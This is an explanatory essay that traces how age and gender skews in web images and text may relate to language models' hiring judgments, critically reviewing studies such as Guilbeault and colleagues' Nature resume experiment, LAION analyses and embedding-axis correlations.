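# From age and gender skews in web images to AI judgments of competence

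## The chain from training data to hiring judgments

Gendered ageism is disadvantage that depends on age and gender together, such as a penalty for older women that older men do not face. Social scientists have mostly looked for it among employers and in the media. It can now also occur in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because employers use them to sort job applications. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites survey figures in which 62% of UK companies use AI for hiring. Large language models learn from web material, in which women tend to appear younger than men. Researchers have only partly worked out whether this age gap produces gendered ageism in the models' hiring judgments.

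In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a name and an occupation and asked it to write a resume with a date of birth, a graduation date, years of relevant experience and a list of skills. They used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. They then gave each resume back to the model with the job title and asked for a score from 1 to 100. The resumes the model wrote for women made them younger and less experienced than the men, and the model gave its highest scores to older men.

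The same article, published in *Nature*, documents that women look younger than men in web images, although US census data show no systematic age gap in the workforce. The resume experiment cannot by itself show that images caused the model's behaviour, because it involved only text. The model received names and job titles and generated resumes and numbers. Guilbeault and colleagues leave the causal mechanisms to future research, and Guilbeault called the explanation "likely complex" in an interview with Reese (2025), in *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women*.

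### Four links

The proposed chain runs from a skewed corpus to a learned association, a generated document, and finally a judgment. A corpus is the text or images on which a model trains. A skew is a difference between how often a group appears in a given form in a dataset and how often it does so in a stated benchmark population.

Training datasets are now web-scale. LAION-400M, a public dataset drawn from the web archive Common Crawl, holds 400 million images with their captions. Researchers can find a skew in such a collection by counting and comparing the results with a benchmark such as the census. To treat the skew as a cause of a model's behaviour, they also need to know that the skewed material was in that model's training data. Outsiders mostly can't check this for commercial models because, as Reese notes, AI companies keep their training methods secret. So far, then, even a large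 skew in Google Images is only a parallel to GPT-4o mini's behaviour, not an established cause of it.

The model represents each word, sentence or image as a list of numbers called an embedding. Items that the model associates with each other have embeddings that lie close together. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the word "intern" has a similarity of 0.50 to a set of words for women and 0.42 to a set of words for men, it leans female by 0.08. Researchers can measure an age lean in the same way, using sets of words for youth and old age.

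Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested how closely a model's gender bias follows its training data. They labelled the perceived gender of almost 200 million people in the dataset and counted how often each of some 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", appeared in the captions of pictures of women and of men. They then compared the counts with the gender bias of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space of embeddings and that had trained on the same pictures. A straight-line fit to the counts predicted 60–70% of the variation in the model's bias. The match is close, but it is still a correlation, because nobody changed the data to see whether the model would change too. The labels also cover gender and race but not age, so the result can't be extended to the association of women with youth.

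To test whether training data causes a behaviour, researchers can edit the corpus, retrain the model and compare the results. *Pythia* (2023), a suite of language models with a public record of each model's training data and its order, made this practical. Its developers repeated part of the training with altered pronouns and left everything else unchanged. In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues generalised the method. They pick the test items on which the model shows the behaviour, find the training documents that match them, rewrite those documents, resume training from a saved copy of the model, and measure what changes. They count a property of the data as a cause if altering it measurably changes the behaviour, even if it is not the only cause and the behaviour does not disappear.

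A test that needs less computing compares a trained model with a copy that has random internal settings. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) reports this comparison for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the gender effects were much smaller in the random copy. The bias therefore comes from training, but this comparison cannot show which documents it comes from.

Training also has more than one stage. A base model learns only to predict text from a large corpus. Post-training then uses selected examples and preferences to turn it into an assistant. A tendency in the finished assistant may come from either stage, so a web skew that matches it may be unrelated. Testing the same model before and after post-training isolates the effect of that stage. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared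 ten such before-and-after pairs and found that post-training greatly enlarged a small advantage for female candidates. Bone and colleagues, also with ten pairs, found that post-training made models less likely to call back older applicants. One would not predict either result from web data alone.

Causal evidence is easiest to get for the generated resumes. If researchers vary only the name in the prompt, any systematic difference between the resumes is an effect of the name. Guilbeault and colleagues did this, so their finding that a woman's name yields a resume for a younger candidate is causal. The connection between this age difference and the association in the embeddings is still only a parallel. To test whether the association causes the difference, someone would have to weaken it inside a model and check whether the model then makes the female candidates older.

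The last link in the chain is the model's judgment of resumes. In the *Nature* study, the resumes that scored well had older applicants, but they also differed in experience and in everything else the model had written, so the correlation between age and score doesn't identify what the model rewarded. Comparing two resumes that differ in only one feature shows whether the model rewards that feature.

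Images can also enter at this last link, but only in some systems. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so an experimenter can swap the photograph on an application and see whether the answer changes. When the input is text alone, a skew in images could affect the answer only if the model was earlier trained on images, or if people who saw them wrote text that ended up in the corpus.

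### Direct and mediated effects

Economists used correspondence experiments to make one-feature comparisons long before language models existed. In these experiments, researchers send employers matched fictitious applications that differ in a signal such as name or age, and compare the responses. A model audit uses the same design but replaces the employer with a language model. Bone and colleagues, for example, showed models a vacancy and two applicants and asked which applicant to call back. They changed one applicant's name and graduation date to produce eight combinations of race, gender and age, and ran each version twenty times, ten with that applicant listed first and ten with that applicant listed second.

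This design measures the direct effect of the group signal, which is the change it causes in a judgment when qualifications are held fixed. This effect is straightforward to interpret for gender but harder for age, because people normally gain experience as they get older. An applicant who graduated thirty years ago but has the same job history as someone five years out of college may seem to have a stalled career, and a low rating could reflect that as much as age.

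The direct effect also leaves something out. A mediated effect runs through something else that the group signal altered, such as the years of experience written into a resume. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, separated the two in an experiment on race with real hiring managers, using three sets of resumes:

- Set A had distinctively white names and the work experience typical of white applicants.
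- Set B had distinctively Black names and the same experience as set A.
- Set C had distinctively Black names and the experience Black applicants would have after discrimination in earlier hiring, at rates taken from a previous field study.

The direct effect, the gap between A and B, was small and statistically insignificant. The mediated effect (called systemic discrimination in the paper) is the gap between B and C, and it made up nearly all of a total difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The managers marked the applicants down even though they knew how the difference in experience had arisen.

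The same three sets would separate the direct and mediated effects in the opening case. If, to use invented numbers, a model gives an average of 90 to the resumes it wrote for men, 91 to those same resumes under women's names, and 88 to the resumes it wrote for women, then the direct effect of a woman's name is +1 and the mediated effect is −3, for a total of −2. An audit that only swaps names would correctly find that the model favours women, and a comparison of the final scores would correctly find that it favours men. Guilbeault and colleagues scored the resumes as the model had written them and did not include men's resumes under women's names, so much of the later evidence has to come from other sources.

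Bohren and colleagues also warn that "equally qualified" has no meaning until the researcher chooses a measure of qualification. A model that marks down a thin resume treats nobody unfairly if the measure is what the resume lists. But if the measure is the ability to do the job, and an earlier step made the resume thin for no good reason, the lower score passes on that injustice.

### Preference and inference

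Economists have two standard explanations for why a name would affect a judgment, which Onuchic (2022) surveys in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*. In taste-based discrimination, the employer prefers one of two equally productive people. In statistical discrimination, the employer cares only about productivity but can't observe it well, and so uses group membership as a clue.

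The economist Edmund Phelps put the statistical version into a formula in 1972. An employer sees a noisy signal of ability, such as a resume, and knows the average of the applicant's group. The best estimate is a weighted mean of the two:

estimate = *w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × group average

Here *w* is the variance of ability within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. Suppose two applicants both have a signal of 80, but one comes from a group that averages 70 and the other from a group that averages 60. If ability and noise each have a variance of 100, *w* is one half, and the estimates are 75 and 70. The employer rates identical resumes five points apart without disliking either group. If the variance of the noise triples, *w* falls to a quarter and the estimates become 72.5 and 65. If the signal has no noise, both estimates are 80.

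This suggests a test. Better information about the applicant should shrink a gap that comes from inference, and there is no such reason for it to shrink one that comes from preference. Wang and colleagues found that when a candidate's profile left out work experience, models imposed an extra penalty on women, Black candidates and disabled candidates, which looks like inference. They leave open whether the implied guesses about each group are accurate. They may well not be: Onuchic also covers models in which employers act on mistaken beliefs, and this is where a skewed corpus would do its damage. A system that had absorbed too low an age for working women would guess too little experience for them, and Phelps's formula would carry the error into every estimate. (For a language model, "preference" and "inference" describe patterns in the output. They imply nothing about motives.)

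### Warmth and competence

Psychologists describe the content of such guesses with two dimensions: warmth, or whether a person or group means well, and competence, or whether they are able to reach their goals. *The neural representation of stereotype content* sets out this scheme, known as the stereotype content model.

People typically stereotype older people as warm but incompetent. In *The Modifiability of the Stereotype Content Model*, Vale, Bisconti and Sublett (2020) gave 717 younger adults a story about an older person in a grocery store. Participants saw the older women as warm and the older men, at first, as colder. In *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model*, Hong and Choi (2025) asked the model to describe the personality of a person of a given age, a hundred times for each decade from 10 to 90. Competence in the descriptions was highest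 at age 30 and declined from 60 onward, while people aged 60 and over were described as relatively warm.

That seems inconsistent with the high resume scores for older men. A likely reason is that a resume lists experience, which tends to grow with age, while a request to describe a 70-year-old's personality gives only the person's age. The two outputs can differ even though both are competence judgments in the broad sense, meaning anything that ranks a person's ability for work, whether a score, a hiring choice, a suggested salary or a written description.

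### Reading the numbers

Researchers report these effects in four main ways. The first is a percentage-point gap, which is one rate minus another. If a model accepts 52 of 100 resumes under men's names and 50 of the same resumes under women's names, the gap is 2 points in favour of men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a gap of 1.92 points in favour of men for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and 5.80 points in favour of women for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Points are easy to confuse with percent. A rise in the callback rate from 10% to 12% is 2 points, but it means 20% more callbacks. Bone and colleagues write that post-trained models are 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, but this figure is a gap in points because it comes from a linear model of callback rates.

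A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Across all the resumes in the *Nature* study, age and score had a correlation of 0.27. An applicant one standard deviation older than average would therefore be expected to score 0.27 standard deviations above average. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation that the line accounts for, here about 7%. The 60–70% that Girrbach and colleagues report is also a squared correlation, equivalent to an *r* of roughly 0.8.

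A standardized difference is an average difference divided by a measure of spread, which makes audits with different scoring scales comparable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an audit of five models in a Japanese setting, found that women's names raised the score of an identical resume by 0.162 points on average. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, about 0.74, gives a standardized difference of 0.22. Because this standard deviation measures how much the paired differences vary, rather than how much scores vary across applicants, a small but very consistent difference can produce a sizable standardized difference.

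The log ratio of hiring rates is the natural logarithm of one group's rate divided by the other's. If a model picks 11.3% of women and 10% of men, the ratio is 1.13 and its logarithm is 0.12. Wang and colleagues found a female advantage of about this size in post-trained models (+0.119, or 13% more often). Zero means equal rates, and swapping the groups changes only the sign. The measure doesn't reflect how common hiring is, though. Rates of 56.5% and 50% give the same log ratio as 11.3% and 10%, but the gap is 6.5 percentage points rather than 1.3.

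## Age and gender in web images, measured against the census

The largest measurement of age in the corpus comes from the same *Nature* article as the resume experiment. Guilbeault and colleagues compared the ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and in every dataset the women were younger on average. They chose age and gender because they could measure both with confidence across the internet, according to Mother Jones' *It's True* (2025). Whether the gap is also a skew depends on the benchmark, and the US workforce data they used are much coarser than the image data.

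### Measuring age in search results

Most of the images come from an earlier study, *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), in which Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues studied how often women and men appear online. They took all 3,495 categories of people in WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, from occupations such as "doctor" to roles such as "neighbour". In August 2020 they searched Google Images for each category and kept the top 100 results. They ran the searches on ten servers in New York, using fresh accounts so that browsing history could not influence the results. For 2,960 categories without a built-in gender, they also ran searches such as "female doctor" and "male doctor".

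Software then cropped the faces so that coders judged one face at a time. The team hired 6,392 coders through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and dropped the 15% who failed an attention check. Three coders judged each face, and the majority decided its gender label. For age, each coder chose one of seven ordered bins: 0–11, 12–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35–54, 55–74, and 75 or over. A face's age score is the average of the three bin numbers, so if two coders chose bin 4 and one chose bin 5, the face scored 4.33. The same procedure gave age scores for 14,709 faces from English Wikipedia articles.

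The 2024 project used only the gender labels. It found that 62% of categories lean male in Google Images, and that the images overstate the share of workers who are men. Averaged over 685 occupations, men made up about 57.5% of the faces but 54% of the workers. The comparison is good because US labour statistics count women and men in each occupation.

The 2025 article turned to the age labels and added several ready-made datasets. Its main results are below.

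| Images | Source of the ages | Women younger by |
|---|---|---|
| Google, plain searches | Coders | 0.37 bins (of 7) |
| Google, "female" and "male" searches | Coders | 0.29 bins (of 7) |
| Wikipedia articles | Coders | 0.71 bins (of 7) |
| Celebrities on IMDb | Birth date and photo date | 6.5 years |
| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Birth date and photo date | 3.27 years |
| Celebrities in Google Images | Birth date and photo date | 5.35 years |
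| UTK (web images) | Algorithm and human checks | 5.12 years |
| Adience (Flickr) | Algorithm and human checks | 0.18 bins (of 8) |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (news sites) | Algorithm and human checks | 0.84 bins (of 5) |
| YouTube Faces | Algorithm | 0.87 bins (of 5) |

The coders' age bins vary in width, from seven years for the third to twenty for the fifth, so a gap measured in bins doesn't convert to a fixed number of years. Based on the midpoints of neighbouring bins, 0.37 bins is about three years for people in their early twenties and five or six for people in their thirties. By the same rough estimate, the Wikipedia gap of 0.71 bins is between six and eleven years.

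In the paired searches, which use the same roles for both genders (such as "female doctor" and "male doctor"), women still look younger than men by 0.29 bins. The overall age gap therefore isn't due only to women appearing more often under younger roles, such as "intern".

Almost any gap is statistically significant in samples this large, so the size of the gap is more informative. The standardized gap, calculated from the article's test statistics and assuming equal numbers of women and men, is about 0.1 in Adience, 0.26 in UTK, 0.5 on IMDb and 0.8 in Labeled Faces in the Wild. It is therefore small in photos that people posted on Flickr and large in news and entertainment. Perhaps editors and casting directors produce much of the gap by choosing who appears, though one Flickr dataset from 2014 is weak evidence for that.

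### Celebrities of known age

In the celebrity datasets, age is calculated from the date of each photo and the celebrity's public birth date, so make-up and camera filters can't produce the age gap between women and men. The most common age for women is in the twenties on all three sites, while for men it is 40 on IMDb and 50 in Google Images.

The celebrity images are weaker evidence of distortion. If film and television employ younger women than men, a website that shows actors at their true ages represents the industry accurately. Guilbeault and colleagues largely accept this, writing that the celebrity results probably reflect hiring biases, status dynamics and the objectification of women in entertainment. They also have no benchmark for the ages of working actors, so the celebrity data show an age gap but can't establish whether the images are skewed.

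The choice of celebrities may not explain the whole gap. The Wikipedia photos come from the biographies of the same celebrities as the IMDb photos, yet the gap on Wikipedia is half as large. This suggests that the choice of photographs matters too, unless the celebrities with a dated Wikipedia photo differ from the rest. Repetition also contributes, since the two sites together hold about seven images per celebrity and a young actress who is photographed often counts many times.

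Whether the pictures distort the true mix of ages and genders or reflect it may matter little to someone looking at them. In Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who did not work on the study, objects to women seeing their lives portrayed as having "a story arc that drops off in their 30s or 40s".

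### Datasets for training vision systems

Developers use the image collections UTK, Adience and Labeled Faces in the Wild to train and test face-recognition software. UTK has over 20,000 faces gathered through search engines and public repositories, Adience comes from Flickr, and Labeled Faces in the Wild comes from online news. These collections matter here because developers train models directly on them, while outsiders can't confirm whether developers do the same with the Google results.

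Women also appear younger than men in two video datasets. YouTube Faces has stills of celebrities from 3,425 videos. CelebV-HQ, a newer set of 35,666 celebrity clips, records age only as young or old and labels 33% of women and 20% of men as young.

The ages in these collections are less reliable than the celebrities' birth dates. The article's main text attributes UTK's ages to algorithms, its methods section adds that people verified them, and a figure caption groups UTK with the datasets of known age. If the ages came mainly from algorithms, the measurement may be partly circular, because a classifier trained on web photos in which women are younger may guess a lower age for a woman whenever the picture is unclear. These datasets agree with the celebrity data, so classifier error is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but that agreement doesn't show how much of UTK's 5.12-year gap is real.

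### The census comparison

The 2025 article bases its claim of distortion on labour statistics. The US government publishes the ages of workers by occupation and the gender of workers by occupation, but not age by gender within each occupation. Guilbeault and colleagues therefore used the median age of women and of men in five broad industries from 2019 to 2023: management; sales; services; production and transportation; and natural resources and construction. They matched 867 of their categories to census occupations, assigned each to its industry, and averaged the image ages within each occupation and then across the occupations in each industry.

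Men were older in the images for all five industries, but in the statistics women were older in sales, services and production in every year, and in natural resources in two of the five years. The article mentions no such reversal for management, where the age gap was wider in the images than in the statistics every year. Guilbeault told Walsh, of UC Berkeley, that "Online images show the opposite of reality", which fits sales, services and production but not management.

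In Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025), Nuria Oliver, who works on beauty filters at the research institute ELLIS Alicante, praised the use of census data as an objective anchor. It is a better anchor than most research on stereotypes has, but an industry median can mislead about the occupations inside it. In an invented industry with two occupations, women average 35 and men 40 in the first, while women average 50 and men 55 in the second. If 80% of the women work in the second occupation and 80% of the men in the first, the industry's women average 47 and its men 43. Women are then four years older than men across the industry, even though they are five years younger in each occupation. Accurate pictures of both occupations would seem to contradict the industry's statistics.

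The image average also gives every occupation equal weight, while the census figure weights each occupation by its number of workers, so a rare job with a large age gap affects the image average far more.

Two other facts in the article make this explanation less likely. The age distributions of women and men across the whole workforce have shown no clear difference since 2009. Workers in occupations with more women are also neither older nor younger than workers in other occupations. The correlation between the share of women and the median age was −0.02 in 2012 and −0.05 in 2023, and it was not significant in any year between. The overall age gap is the sum of the average gap within occupations and the gap that arises because women and men work in different occupations. If the total and the second part are both near zero, the first must be too. So an average gap of several years across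 occupational images looks like a distortion.

This argument holds only for the average across occupations, and only approximately, because the published correlation weights each occupation equally. Men could be much older than women in some occupations and much younger in others. In a profession that admitted few women until recently, most of the women would be younger, and images that showed this would be accurate. Only age-by-gender figures for individual occupations could show whether Google misrepresents the ages of, say, female surgeons.

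The article also reports a correlation of 0.13 between ages in the images and ages in the industry statistics, which accounts for under 2% of the variation. Even perfectly accurate images would correlate weakly with the statistics if workers' ages differ a lot between jobs in the same industry, because every occupation in an industry gets the same benchmark age. The narrow confidence interval, 0.11 to 0.15, is consistent with a calculation that treats each occupation, gender and year as a separate data point (867 × 2 × 5, or 8,670), although the statistics contain only 50 distinct ages. Comparing the direction of the gap industry by industry gives better evidence than this correlation.

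The census benchmark also covers only about a quarter of the 3,495 categories. The rest, such as "neighbour", have no matching occupation, so there is no workforce figure to compare with the age gap in the images. Comparing them with the general population instead would, if anything, make the gap look stranger, because American women outlive men. The statistics are also limited to the US, while the images come from many websites. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran their searches from six cities around the world, but this tests what Google returns, not how old workers are in other countries. Oliver lists the reliance on US data among the study's limitations and would like to see the work extended to other regions.

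### Status, earnings and the pay gap

The age gap is only weakly correlated with an occupation's status and earnings, although the article's abstract calls it starkest where these are higher. A sample of 1,002 Americans rated the status and prestige of the 867 occupations, and higher ratings went with a higher chance that men look older than women in the images (*r* = 0.08). The correlation was 0.11 for both an official measure of prestige and median earnings. The correlation between an occupation's pay gap and its age gap in the images was 0.04.

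Squaring these correlations shows that they account for 0.6%, 1.2%, 1.2% and 0.16% of the variation, so a job's pay tells you very little about the ages in its pictures. If half of all occupations were well paid and men looked older in half of all occupations, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that men looked older in 55.5% of the well-paid occupations and 44.5% of the others. With a correlation of 0.04, the figures would be 52% and 48%.

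The plain Google searches yielded about 47 usable faces per category. Splitting these by gender leaves few faces for estimating the age gap in any single occupation, and the resulting noise probably weakens the measured correlation with status. The true correlation could be stronger than 0.08.

The pay-gap result has a different problem. Its 4,444 data points, like those for earnings, come from only about 750 occupations. The analysis counts each occupation once for every year of pay data, but the images all come from a single month, so the repeats add little information. With 750 independent data points, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to 0.07 in either direction, so 0.11 would still stand out but 0.04 would not. Guilbeault and colleagues report that the results hold under a range of statistical controls, but the pay-gap correlation is too small to matter much even if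 it is real.

### Make-up, filters and the coders' eyes

The Google and Wikipedia gaps concern apparent age, which can differ from real age. Women may wear more make-up, or more of their photos may be filtered. Oliver points to work at her institute in which beauty filters made people look 5.87 years younger on average. That is probably more than the Google gap, so heavier filtering of women's photos could in principle explain a good part of it. If the share of photos with such a filter were 40 percentage points higher for women than for men (an invented figure), women would look 2.3 years younger on average than men of the same real age.

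Solène Delecourt, a co-author, told Walsh that the team also looked at text because of this concern, since make-up can't affect how women appear in text. Women skew young there too, but that doesn't show what caused the pattern in images. The celebrity data are a more direct answer to the objection, at least for celebrities.

In a separate check on ordinary faces, coders judged the ages of people whose real ages the team knew. Guilbeault and colleagues report that these judgments were accurate and showed no gender bias. If make-up regularly made women look years younger, the coders should have underestimated the women's ages. The check is less reassuring if those photos had less make-up and retouching than the average search result.

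Age is harder to judge than gender. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, asked three people to label each of about 35,000 figures in Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images. All three agreed on gender for 92.5% of the figures but on age for only 48.8%, even with just five age groups to choose from. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.89 for gender and 0.44 for age, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such disagreement makes the age of each face less certain, but it would create a false age gap between women and men only if coders erred in opposite directions for the two genders, or by different amounts.

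About two-thirds of the coders in the *Nature* study were under 35, and younger people may well see age differently. But the gap holds when the analysis controls for the coders' demographics and how well they agreed, and when it uses the most common age bin instead of the average. The team reports that even a hypothetical gender bias among the coders would not change the gap's direction. The gap also holds whether or not faces were cropped or images repeated across searches, and for both photographs and drawn avatars.

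The objection that make-up makes women look younger matters much less to what a vision model could learn from web images than to the claim that the web over-represents young women. A model trained on the images receives pixels without birth dates, so if a woman of 45 looks 38 in her photo, the training data contain a woman who looks 38.

### LAION and image generators

Google's first hundred results reflect its ranking as well as the images on the web. Large training sets are closer to what a model is trained on. The annotation of LAION-400M by Girrbach and colleagues has no age labels, but Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, measured age and gender together in LAION-5B, its much larger successor. They randomly sampled about a million image addresses from the dataset's two main parts, downloaded the 464,161 images that were still available, and found 79,902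 faces large enough to analyse. Two automatic classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated the age and gender of each face.

Both found too many young women and too many older men. According to FairFace, women are over-represented below the age of 30 and men above it; DeepFace, which guesses older ages in general, puts the crossover at 40. The measure of over-representation is Ducher's Z, which for a positive association is

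Z = (observed share − expected share) / (largest possible share − expected share)

The expected share is the share a group would have if age and gender were unrelated. For women aged 20 to 29, Z was 0.35. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that women are 42% of all faces and people in their twenties are 30%. Women in their twenties would then have an expected share of 12.6% and a largest possible share of 30%. A Z of 0.35 puts their actual share 35% of the way from 12.6% to 30%, at 18.7%. Women would therefore make up 62% of the faces in their twenties, compared with 42% of all faces.

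This is the closest to a replication of the *Nature* result on a real training corpus, and it uses different images and methods. However, it shares the weakness of automatic labels. FairFace puts a face in the right age group only 60% of the time on its own benchmark, DeepFace's age estimates are off by 4.65 years on average, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues warn that the two may have the same biases. The human labels that Garcia and colleagues released for Google Conceptual Captions include both age and gender, and would allow a check on a smaller scale. Z is also calculated only within the dataset, so it shows that age and gender are associated in LAION but not how far either departs from the workforce.

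The LAION study analyses race, which Guilbeault and colleagues did not do in their *Nature* article. Marian Blanco Ruiz, a lecturer in audiovisual communication, told Science Media Centre Spain that research of this kind should also consider how gender combines with race and class. In LAION, people over 60 are under-represented across most racial groups according to FairFace, and older Black people are under-represented according to both classifiers. An older Black woman therefore belongs to several groups that the dataset tends to leave out.

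Image generators trained on such collections tend to depict women as younger than men. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) examined pictures of professionals from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram and found signs of ageing, such as grey hair or wrinkles, in 29.8% of the men and 15.6% of the women. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) ran a more controlled test. It prompted four generators for a realistic photograph of a man or a woman in each of 20 occupations, starting each pair from the same random noise so that only the gender word differed. The women looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, with average gaps from 1.8 to 9.1 years. The gap also appeared in plain portraits with no occupation.

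The gender word therefore caused the difference in apparent age, but the role of the training data is untested. Two of the four generators are versions of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION images. However, nobody has retrained a generator on images with the age gap removed, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues caution that imbalances in a dataset do not translate simply into bias in a model.

The age gap is much more strongly related to pay in the generated images than in Google's. In three of the four generators, the gap widened as the median wage rose, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.65 in size, compared with 0.11 for earnings in the *Nature* study. The generators may exaggerate a weak pattern in their training data. The difference could also come from the method. Chakraborty and colleagues chose 20 occupations and produced 50 matched pairs for each, which gives much less noisy estimates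 than a few dozen assorted search results. Searching for images of the same 20 occupations, with as many faces for each, would help distinguish between these explanations.

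## Age and gender in web text and word embeddings

Guilbeault and colleagues also looked for the age gap in text, using language models trained on billions of words from the web. Rather than counting young and old women in the text, they measured how close each of the 3,495 categories of people from the image searches is, in a model's embeddings, to words for women, men, youth and old age. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, categories more associated with men also tend to be more associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. But two embedding scores can correlate strongly for reasons unrelated to occupations.

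### Placing a word on two axes

Programs such as word2vec learn embeddings by predicting words from their neighbours in a corpus. Words used in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, even if they never appear in the same sentence. "Nurse" often appears in the same contexts as "she" and "her", so training moves its embedding towards theirs.

The scoring method comes from Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*. A category *w* gets one score for gender and one for age:

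gender(*w*) = average cos(*w*, male words) − average cos(*w*, female words)

age(*w*) = average cos(*w*, old words) − average cos(*w*, young words)

Guilbeault and colleagues defined the male pole with "man", "his", "he", "male" and "boy", and the female pole with the five matching words. They used "child", "teenager" and "adolescent" for the young pole and "adult", "senior" and "elder" for the old pole. They then rescaled the gender and age scores to run from 0 to 1, which does not affect the correlation.

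Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose each pole has one word and every vector has length 1, so that the cosine of two vectors is the sum of their products, coordinate by coordinate. Let "woman" be (0.96, 0.28), "man" (0.28, 0.96), "child" (1, 0) and "adult" (0.8, 0.6). With "intern" at (0.96, −0.28) and "director" at (0.6, 0.8), all invented numbers, the scores are:

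| | cos with "woman" | cos with "man" | Gender score | cos with "child" | cos with "adult" | Age score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intern | 0.84 | 0.00 | −0.84 | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| director | 0.80 | 0.94 | +0.14 | 0.60 | 0.96 | +0.36 |

"Intern" leans female and young, and "director" leans old and slightly male. Subtracting the poles first gives the same scores. The female–male axis is "man" minus "woman", or (−0.68, 0.68), and its dot product with "intern" is again −0.84. The young–old axis is "adult" minus "child", or (−0.2, 0.6).

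Word2vec gives each word a single vector, but in GPT-2 a word's vector changes with the sentence around it, so a list of isolated words defines a pole poorly. Guilbeault and colleagues therefore built each gender pole from 50 sentences. The male pole includes "he is a boy" and "his hobbies are very masculine", and the female pole uses the same sentences with the gender switched. Subtracting one pole from the other cancels most of what the paired sentences share. The researchers built the age poles in the same way.

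The paper reports the same pattern in eight other models, which were trained on data collected between 2013 and 2023 and include word2vec, GloVe, FastText, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-4. The result is therefore not specific to GPT-2 or to the Reddit-linked pages it was trained on. But every replication constructs the axes in the same way, so a flaw in that method would affect them all.

### The angle between the axes

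Gender and age scores can be correlated even for words that mean nothing. On the axes of the worked example, four nonsense words with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have gender scores of −0.68, 0.68, 0.68 and −0.68, and age scores of −0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.6. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.89, which is the cosine of the 26.6-degree angle between the axes.

This is a general result. Call the female–male axis *g* and the young–old axis *a*. If the word vectors vary equally in all directions, the covariance of the two scores is proportional to *g* · *a*, and their standard deviations are proportional to the lengths of the axes. The correlation is then

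*r* = *g* · *a* / (|*g*| |*a*|) = cos(angle between the axes)

Two axes about 30 degrees apart would therefore give a correlation of 0.87 for any evenly spread list of words, whatever its subject. The correlation across the 3,495 categories would then measure only the angle between the axes, and the tiny p-value would show only that the axes are not perpendicular. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans point out that words' positions on nearly parallel axes correlate highly, and they report both the angle and the correlation when they compare gender with class, whereas the *Nature* article gives only the correlation.

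Real embeddings are not evenly spread. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) explains that vectors can crowd together so tightly that a similarity of 0.95 is low, because two random words average 0.99. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found far more of this crowding in GPT-2 than in BERT. But crowding alone does not invalidate the formula. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that the average similarity of random words largely reflects the average vector, and a correlation subtracts averages. Whether the formula holds depends on how the vectors spread around that average.

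A few dimensions could dominate here. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces most of the similarity between words in such models to a small number of "rogue dimensions". If one of these also varied a lot between categories, axes that are almost perpendicular could be highly correlated. For example, two axes of length 1 that overlap in a single dimension, where each has a value of 0.3, are 85 degrees apart. If the categories' standard deviation in that dimension is eight times what it is in the others, the correlation is still 0.86.

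Angles as small as 30 degrees seem to be unusual between distinct concepts. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) compared 28 axes, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, in Google's Gemma 3 models. Many pairs of axes had a cosine below 0.05, and many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. The study used word pairs and the models' input embeddings, so its figures do not apply directly to GPT-2 and its sentences, but they make it more likely that a correlation of 0.87 comes partly from something other than the meanings of "male" and "old".

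One check would be to publish the angle and score words that do not describe people, such as "gravel" and "Tuesday". If those words also gave about 0.87, the result would not be specific to occupations. The team's data and code are online, so this would take little work.

Even nearly parallel gender and age axes would be a finding about web text, because the method doesn't require "male" to line up with "old". The axes could have been perpendicular or reversed. The claim about occupations is weaker because each category has just one age score. The correlation shows that female-leaning categories lean young, but it does not compare women and men within a category, as the image searches did. Comparing the age scores of "female surgeon" and "male surgeon" would come closer to that.

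### Census ages and longer word lists

Census data are a good benchmark for comparing occupations, and they show almost no correlation between the share of women in a US occupation and the median age of its workers. If the embedding scores measure how text portrays workers' gender and age, that portrayal differs greatly from the actual workforce.

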